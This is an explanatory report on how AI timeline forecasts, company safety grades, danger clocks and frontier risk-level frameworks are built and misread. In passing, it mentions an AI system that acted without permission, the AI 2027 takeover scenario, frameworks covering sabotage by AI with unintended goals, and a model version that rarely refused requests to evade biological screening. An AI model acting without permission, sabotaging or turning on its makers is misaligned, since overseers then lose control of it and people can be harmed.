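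Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years, which makes that person's probability curve almost flat at zero. If one respondent in ten has such a curve, the pooled average can't rise above 90%, and it reaches 50% only when the other nine average 56%. Replacing 100 million with another enormous number would not change the pooled median, but it would change a simple average of the years, which is useless here. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of 784,000. If "never" counts as 100 million years, fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce that mean.

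### Two forecasts of 2032

Two invented forecasters, Lena and Omar, both give 2032 as their median for AI that can do nearly all office work. The table shows the chance each gives that such AI will have arrived by different dates.

| By the end of | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 10% |
| 2028 | 1% | 25% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| 2034 | 90% | 57% |
| 2050 | 100% | 80% |
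| Ever | 100% | 85% |

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on emergency safeguards. They would prevent $10 billion of damage if the AI arrives before 2029, but would be worthless if it arrives later, because a permanent system will be ready by then. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of arrival before 2029 is above 10%. Their expected value is $2.5 billion under Omar's 25% forecast and $100 million under Lena's 1%, so the government should buy them if it trusts Omar's forecast but not if it trusts Lena's. Both forecasts have a median of 2032, so the government can't make this decision from the median alone.

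The median is the right figure for some other choices. Suppose the same government is choosing when to open a retraining centre for office workers, and each year too early costs as much as each year too late. It should open the centre when the chance that the AI has arrived reaches 50%, which is in 2032 on either forecast. But if a year too late costs nine times as much as a year too early, it should open the centre when that chance reaches 10%. In general, the right threshold is the cost of a year too early divided by the sum of the two costs. With the 10% threshold, Lena would open the centre at the end of 2030 and Omar at the end of 2027.

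The late end of the forecast matters to a student considering training for one of these office jobs. Lena forecasts that the AI will certainly be able to do the job by 2050, but Omar leaves a one-in-five chance that it won't. That chance may be enough to justify the training.

The pooled 2023 forecast resembles Omar's more than Lena's. People quote its median of 2047, but it also gave a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey.

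### All tasks or all occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled median was 2116, which is 69 years later than the median for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close.

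The gap appeared in three surveys. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, gives medians of 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations in the 2016 survey, 2060 and 2164 in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible causes. The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about actual jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although the question was only about when machines would be capable of it.

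Adamczewski combined the two questions, giving them equal weight. He also used the middle respondent's probability in each year instead of the average.

| Question and pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions, middle respondent | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

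The year 2843 comes from averaging in people whose forecast curves stay near zero for centuries. Using the median respondent instead makes the late end of the range earlier, but it hardly changes the 50% year when the two questions are kept separate. The 2073 figure comes mainly from combining the two questions.

Readers rarely see the later date, the one for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He thinks publishing two dates mostly lets readers pick the one they like. A combined figure prevents that, but it averages two answers that contradict each other.

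All these dates are now history. Experts have underestimated AI progress since 2023, and few people who follow the subject would give 2116 today.

### Current dates and their definitions

Recent forecasts still depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives it a 50% chance by 2028. He expects full AGI, which would match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, to take another three to six years. A newspaper could give Legg's date for "AGI" as 2028 or the early 2030s, depending on which definition it used.

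A Metaculus question that defines AGI by four conditions has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, although in 2020 the median was 50 years away. 80,000 Hours considers the question's definition of AGI poor. For another Metaculus question, about a weaker kind of AGI, *Timelines to AGI*, an undated page by the campaign group PauseAI, lists a median of 2027.

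The LEAP panel's median dates are much later. In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert's year for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here meant a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

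These years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Panelists first gave the chance of that happening, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then gave the year they expected AGI if it did arrive by then. An expert who holds both median views therefore sees only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%). The same experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation between the two dates puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median without mentioning the condition, so readers could easily take it to mean an even chance by that year.

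Panelists were also forecasting an unusual event, the point when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after a company builds it. That, and the requirement that AI beat strong professionals in every such occupation, probably explains part of the gap between 2050 and Legg's 2028. Experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress again. In the same round, they expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, the evaluator METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

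### The scenario named after a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and rapidly becomes superhuman. Readers took the title as the forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten the same day, answered "sort of no" to the question of whether the team thought things would move this fast, since Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2031 for AGI.

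The title refers to the mode, the single most likely year. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long late tail, so the mode tends to come before the median. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives a 3% chance of arrival in 2025, 12% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 49% in later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2028, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 35%.

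The authors added a note explaining this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Even they sometimes treat the distinction loosely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said people could debate whether the dates meant "the median or the mode or whatever", and that the authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely.

The medians have moved a long way, both earlier and later. This table shows the two men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

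| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers misreported the delay that the AI Futures Project announced around the end of 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror wrongly compared the old mode with the output of a new model with every input set to its median. That output can differ a good deal from the median of many runs. The four newspapers also attributed it to Kokotajlo, although the group's website was showing Lifland's inputs by default.

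Comparing an old mode with a new median exaggerates the change. The gap between the mode of 2027 and Lifland's median of January 2035 is about eight years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. The group accepts part of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the medians for an Automated Coder earlier again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI was completing longer programming tasks sooner than they had expected, and Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He cut his estimate of the length of task an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years of a person's work to one.

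In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and changed what the dates meant. It admitted that it had never been clear whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the authors had assumed they didn't. The forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so part of any difference between the January and August medians could come from the new assumption.

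*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the group's latest position. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On this one measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. All the authors now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

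The update's subtitle says it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", but omits the condition about a slowdown. Nine days later, the news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline saying that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline gives an early date but no probability, so both someone with Omar's forecast and someone who is nearly certain it will happen next year could agree with it.

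### When the median is the fairest single year

Forecasters who can give only one year have good reasons to choose the median. The mean doesn't work, because any chance of "never" makes it infinite. The mode can be a year that the forecaster considers unlikely. The median moves very little if a few people change their answer from 2200 to never, and its meaning is simple and easy to remember.

A median year is a fair summary if early and late arrival matter about equally to the reader and "never" is a small part of the forecast. A person who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 55% chance of never arriving has no median year, but gives early arrival three times the probability that Lena does. For anyone preparing against a dangerous technology, preparing too late is usually much worse than preparing too early, so the year by which arrival has a 10% or 20% chance is more useful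 than the median.

A change in the median can also mislead. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2036. In the 2023 survey, the 10% year was 2037, one year later, even though the median had moved 20 years earlier. A government worried about being caught unprepared would have wrongly concluded from the median that early automation had become more likely.

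The AI Futures Project told a reader of its blog that the late tail is long partly because it expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly further in the future. If AI doesn't arrive soon, the remaining uncertainty is spread over more years. Adamczewski advises against giving the median alone, even when space is very short. He would write that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, which adds only one number and makes the uncertainty obvious.

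### Why a date doesn't measure danger

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts of when AI would reach certain abilities. The Guardian's headline in January 2026 was that an AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal how long was left until the end. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, the attack on humanity comes after AI reaches those abilities, in 2030 at the earliest, and only if the AI has goals that its makers didn't intend.

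People can agree on how likely AI is to surpass humans by 2100 and still disagree sharply about the danger, as the sceptics and the concerned forecasters did. LEAP's panelists also forecast the harm from AI separately from its arrival. An earlier arrival adds to the danger if it leaves too little time to prepare, but how much it adds depends on what people would do with more time.

Lifland considers the time between AGI and vastly superhuman AI at least as important to forecast as the arrival of AGI, though it gets far less attention. If AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence takes another ten years, governments can observe the first systems and write rules for the next ones. If it takes six months, they will have to rely on the rules they already have.

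## Index audits: how company grades and danger clocks are built

A p(doom) and a median year each answer one question, even if that question is vague. A composite index combines answers to dozens of questions into one score, so its makers have to decide how much each answer counts. According to a 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission, people who build such indexes should state a theory of what they are measuring, justify their weights and run a sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result under other reasonable choices to see how much it changes. The makers of AI safety grades and danger clocks usually offer some theory, but their published methods include no sensitivity analysis. Anyone can do part of that analysis using the published scores.

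### From 37 indicators to one letter

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains and sent it to seven outside reviewers: six academics and the head of a youth advocacy group.

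Each reviewer reads the evidence in a domain and gives every company one letter grade for it. Reviewers don't score the indicators, and there is no fixed rule for how much each indicator counts, so two reviewers who agree on every fact can give different grades. On current harms, for example, Alibaba Cloud had better benchmark results than reviewers expected, but its AI also acted without permission in one incident. The grade depends on which of these a reviewer thinks matters more.

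The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3, a C is 2, a D is 1 and an F is 0. It adds 0.3 for a plus and subtracts 0.3 for a minus. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
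|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
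| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which are rounded down to get the letters. OpenAI scored 2.54 for risk assessment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, but the table shows a C+, which is worth 2.3. All nine companies' published scores are higher than the average of their letter grades.

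The institute explains its choice of domains fairly well. Most of them follow the European Union's code of practice for AI and a similar G7 process, and it added existential safety because leading researchers have called for companies to plan for extreme risks. It doesn't explain why each domain should count for a sixth of the grade. Equal weights for domains mean unequal weights for indicators, because existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer treats the indicators within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator counts for 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator for 1.7%.

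The index also measures a company's practices, which only partly determine how dangerous the company is. A company with weak models and no safety policy could easily be less dangerous than one with the strongest models and a good policy. Anthropic has the best grade and also built Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Mistral's F doesn't mean its models are the most dangerous of the nine.

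### How a strong domain pays for a weak one

In an ordinary average, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. Statisticians call this compensation, and the index allows a lot of it. Anthropic's existential safety grade is a D+, which means its score is between 1.3 and 1.7. If the reviewers had all given Anthropic an F in that area, its overall score would have dropped by less than 0.3, to about 2.4, and it would still have had a C+.

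That is reasonable only if the domains can substitute for each other. Publishing more information doesn't seem to make up for having no plan to control a very powerful AI system. A reader who mainly worries about extinction would do better to look at the D+ instead of the C+.

A geometric mean lets high scores make up less for low ones than an ordinary average does, because one very low score drags down the whole result. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, partly for this reason. Anthropic's six letter grades have a geometric mean of 2.45, only slightly below their ordinary average. OpenAI drops from 2.10 to 2.05 and Google DeepMind from 1.95 to 1.87. But the other six companies all have an F in existential safety, which counts as zero, so their geometric means are also zero. Meta would tie with Mistral, which seems wrong. The rule is too crude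 for this scale, where an F covers everything from zero to just under 0.7.

One could also grade each company by its worst domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at 1.3, Google DeepMind would get 1.0 and every other company would fail. A milder option is to give existential safety half the weight and let the other five domains split the rest. On the letter values, Anthropic would then score 2.05, which is a C.

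Compensation can also hide change over time. In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic scored 2.67, also a C+. Since then, its grade for risk assessment has fallen from B to C+ and its grade for information sharing from A- to B+, while its grades in the other four domains have risen. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by 0.01.

### What rounding does to the grades

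The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.10 (C) in July 2025, 2.31 (C+) in December, and 2.28 (C) in July 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a drop of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's grade, and the scorecard marks the change with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but its grade stayed at C. The index also grades OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the text that introduces the results.

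The institute always rounds down, which is defensible if a grade is meant to show that a company has reached a standard. Rounding to the nearest grade would be equally normal and would change six of the nine results. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would each get a D, and xAI and DeepSeek would pass with a D-. One of the index's main findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe, but only Mistral would fail if grades were rounded to the nearest.

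Small differences between reviewers can also change a company's overall grade. If one of five reviewers in a domain had given a company a C+ instead of a C, its domain score would have risen by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. OpenAI needed two such changes to keep its C+, and Anthropic needed four for a B-. Outsiders can't tell how likely that was, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C may come from five reviewers who all gave a C, or from a panel split between B and D. Confidentiality presumably lets reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

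The panel has also changed. Of the eight people who graded the December edition, two have left, and one new reviewer has joined. Not everyone grades every domain. A score change of a few hundredths between editions could come from the reviewers as easily as from the companies.

### Which places in the ranking are solid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade in every domain than any of the other six companies. They therefore remain the top three however the domains are weighted, whether existential safety counts for nine-tenths of the overall grade or for nothing.

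Anthropic's first place depends little on how the index weights its six domains. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic only in risk assessment, by less than a quarter of a point. If the other five domains were weighted equally, risk assessment would need at least two-thirds of the total weight for OpenAI to come first.

Meta's fourth place depends more on the weights, because Meta did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms. Reviewers cited Meta's record on child safety, including a $375 million jury finding. The current harms domain would need between 38% and 49% of the weight, instead of 17%, to put either Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta. This is a large change, but not an absurd one for somebody who cares mostly about harm AI is already doing.

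The order of fifth and sixth place means almost nothing. Z.ai scores 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a gap that one reviewer could create by changing a single domain grade by one step. Alibaba Cloud has a better letter grade in governance and at least as good a grade in every other domain, so Z.ai's lead comes entirely from decimals that the letters leave out. If Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.3 points in governance, raising that domain's weight from 16.7% to 19.4% would swap the two companies. Dropping current harms from the index might put xAI above both, but the letter grades are too coarse to confirm this.

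Some coverage still got the order wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### Grading what companies disclose

Reweighting can't fix gaps in the evidence. The Future of Life Institute says that it relies mostly on public information, cannot verify what companies report and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It leaves out some important subjects, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

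One indicator for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. xAI answered for the December 2025 edition but not for the next one, and its grade in that domain fell from C to D. Meta answered only for the later edition, and its grade rose from D- to D+. Other evidence also changed, so the survey probably explains only part of these changes. Another indicator in the same domain is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that shares everything it knows could still lose credit for disagreeing with that policy.

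Reviewers also have to decide how to grade companies that disclose little. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had published little about how staff can report safety concerns, and there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Some reviewers thought there was nothing to grade, while others noted the clean record. Z.ai got an F in governance, lower than the D- for Alibaba Cloud, where reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation.

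Chinese companies are also hard to grade because they tend to follow draft standards and government rules instead of publishing voluntary commitments. The institute sensibly gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law for each domain, but it leaves each reviewer to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying that law.

For current harms, the index relies heavily on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor and warns that the domain probably understates the real harm. Benchmarks don't capture suicides that families blame on chatbots, damage to education or the concentration of power. Two new indicators in the 2026 edition, on safety incidents and military use, partly address this but make the domain's grades harder to compare with those from December.

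### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, has a narrower and more open system. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, where 25% means the company partly addresses it and 75% means the company addresses it in substantial detail. They then took a weighted average within each of four dimensions and gave the dimensions equal weight.

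| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

SaferAI's system does better on the handbook's tests than the AI Safety Index. It has an explicit theory, and SaferAI publishes the weights and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a critic can dispute any of them. The weights still come from the raters' judgement of what matters. The raters also considered compensation in a few places. Where two practices can serve the same purpose, such as a company's own rigorous testing and testing by outsiders, they count the higher score instead of averaging the two.

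Stelling and colleagues report no sensitivity analysis, and the ranking needs one because modest changes to the weights would alter it. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes from governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would be first. Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind and would fall behind if risk treatment counted for more than about 32%.

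The ranking by Stelling and colleagues conflicts most clearly with the AI Safety Index over Meta, which scores below Google DeepMind in all six of the Index's domains. The scorecard AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credit only firm written commitments in the framework, while the other two also count things like published safety research. Google DeepMind's framework has many phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lowered its score. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the Index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, graded by the Index's reviewers, and Google DeepMind still came out ahead, with a C to Meta's C-. Some of the difference between the two results may reflect newer versions of the frameworks, and some must come from how the graders read them.

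A good score for a framework is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. A company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but readers of a ranking might not see the disclosure.

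### Clocks without a formula

IMD's AI Safety Clock is less well supported than either set of grades. The business school made its largest single adjustment in September 2025, a year after the clock started, moving it forward four minutes to 20 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2025). IMD (2026) attributes the latest move, by two minutes to 18 in March 2026, to better language models, the spread of AI agents that act on their own, and the use of AI in infrastructure and weapons.

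The clock tracks how sophisticated AI is, how independently it can act and how much it can do in the physical world, and sets these against progress in regulation. The school follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds on a private dashboard, and adds expert opinions. The school's description of the method gives no weights and no formula for turning these inputs into minutes, so nobody else can reproduce a reading or run a sensitivity analysis on it.

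IMD presents its approach as more rigorous than the p(doom)s of people like Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, which it calls speculative and subjective. Its dashboard may well be thorough, but the last step, choosing between 18 minutes and 17, is also a judgement. IMD defends mixing data with expert opinion by citing research that found combined assessments more accurate. That research applies to predictions that can turn out right or wrong, such as election forecasts, whereas there is no true number of minutes to midnight for the clock to match.

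A minute on this clock doesn't represent a fixed amount of time, probability or danger, so the four-minute move in 2025 doesn't mean that the danger grew twice as much as it did before the two-minute move in 2026. The clock format can still encourage readers to extrapolate. The clock advanced 11 minutes in 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight in late summer 2028, but the school makes no such prediction.

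Good and bad developments also offset each other in the clock's reading. In the six months before the March reading, the European Union began enforcing its AI law, which should have moved the hands back, and the US government pressed AI companies to remove safeguards, which should have moved them forward. The school published only the net result, so readers can't tell whether it counted the law as half a minute or five minutes.

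The older Doomsday Clock works in much the same way, but is presented less as a measurement. Each year, the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* assesses the state of the world and decides where to set the hands, as described in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The board considers nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and disruptive technologies, including AI. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

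In 2026 the board moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight. ITWeb lists tension between nuclear powers, climate change, failing international cooperation and AI among the reasons, but nobody can say how many of the four seconds were due to AI. The first move, made by the editor in 1949, was four minutes, sixty times as large. The clock is now so close to midnight that the board has to move it by seconds. It has also moved backwards eight times, and in 1991 it stood at 17 minutes to midnight.

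Midnight on the *Bulletin*'s clock stands for the destruction of civilisation. On the business school's clock, it stands for AI outside human control causing significant harm, which is a much milder event and ought to be more likely, yet that clock is almost 13 times as far from midnight. The readings don't contradict each other, because the clocks have no common scale, but for the same reason neither shows how AI compares with other dangers.

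### What the makers say in defence

Graders mostly defend their grades as a way to pressure companies. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition can reward companies for putting profit before safety, and that making their practices visible and comparable counteracts this. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed A to F grades on seven criteria in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, also hoping to start a race to the top. Whether companies respond to grades has to be judged from their record after earlier editions.

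Comparison can also help without relying on shame. When one company commits to something, such as outside audits, its competitors find it harder to argue that the commitment is impractical. Companies could improve a lot just by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that matched the best existing practice on each of their 65 criteria would score 54%, while the median company scores 18% and the best one 34%.

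Defenders of the clocks say they get people talking. When an interviewer asked Daniel Holz, a physicist who works with the *Bulletin*, about estimates of a 10% chance of extinction from AI, he was glad that people around the world could finally discuss such risks. This is a fair argument for using a clock as a symbol, which needs no formula, but it does little to justify reporting a two-minute change as though somebody had measured it.

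The argument about pressure is stronger for the grades, but it makes the choice of average more important. The Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Under the present rule, one extra grade point in any domain adds 0.17 to the total, so a company that only wants a better letter should start where improvement is easiest, which is unlikely to be existential safety. With a geometric mean, an extra point on Anthropic's letters would add 0.24 in existential safety but only 0.11 in information sharing.

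## Risk levels in company frameworks and law

A company doesn't have to act on a C+ in the AI Safety Index, but a risk level is supposed to trigger safeguards. The public label is a by-product of the procedure for triggering them.

### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts with the threat of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

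OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a High threshold for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold for abilities that could open unprecedented new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

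OpenAI tested Astra with automated evaluations and with experts. In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The conditions don't specify how many systems count as "many", so people have to judge whether results like these are enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to overrule the group.

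Finally, the level triggers safeguards, which a High model needs before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal it or it could do damage from inside the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed the Critical level.

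### Ability, safeguards or remaining risk

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological dangers, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every such request. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the change in safeguards gave no reason to change its High rating for biology, although the first version would have been much more dangerous in the hands of someone intending harm.

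Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe safeguards. In 2023 the term covered both models and protections, but Anthropic narrowed it to protections in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrows it again, to the protections that current models already have. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for more capable models, and now describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. For example, if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons, the developer should have a strong argument that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

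Anthropic covers remaining risk in separate Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The company has to estimate the danger each threat still poses after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to what most readers want to know, but it takes a long document and doesn't fit in a short label.

Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. The third version, from September 2025, places the first cybersecurity level at the point where a model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert threshold so that staff can prepare before a model reaches the level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the level.

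| Label | What it describes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, Critical | The model's ability in one category |
| Anthropic: ASL-2, ASL-3 | The protections around a model |
| Anthropic: Risk Report | The danger that remains with protections in place |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Ability, defined partly by the harm it could add |

Nobody can therefore rank models from different companies by their levels. The companies also list different threats. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems with the wrong goals, and for automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic's flaw-finding model Mythos has no equivalent of Astra's Critical rating, but that doesn't show which of the two is better at hacking.

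Even one company's levels are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had four levels. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium overall because of its ability to persuade people, and Low in the other categories. The 2025 revision moved persuasion out of the framework and dropped the Low and Medium levels, so GPT-4o's persuasion result would no longer affect any level.

### Levels given in doubt

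The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic concluded about some of their recent models.

| Model | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below the threshold for automating AI research, but hard to be sure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | High for cybersecurity |
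| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | The same as GPT-6.2 Sol, and High for AI self-improvement |

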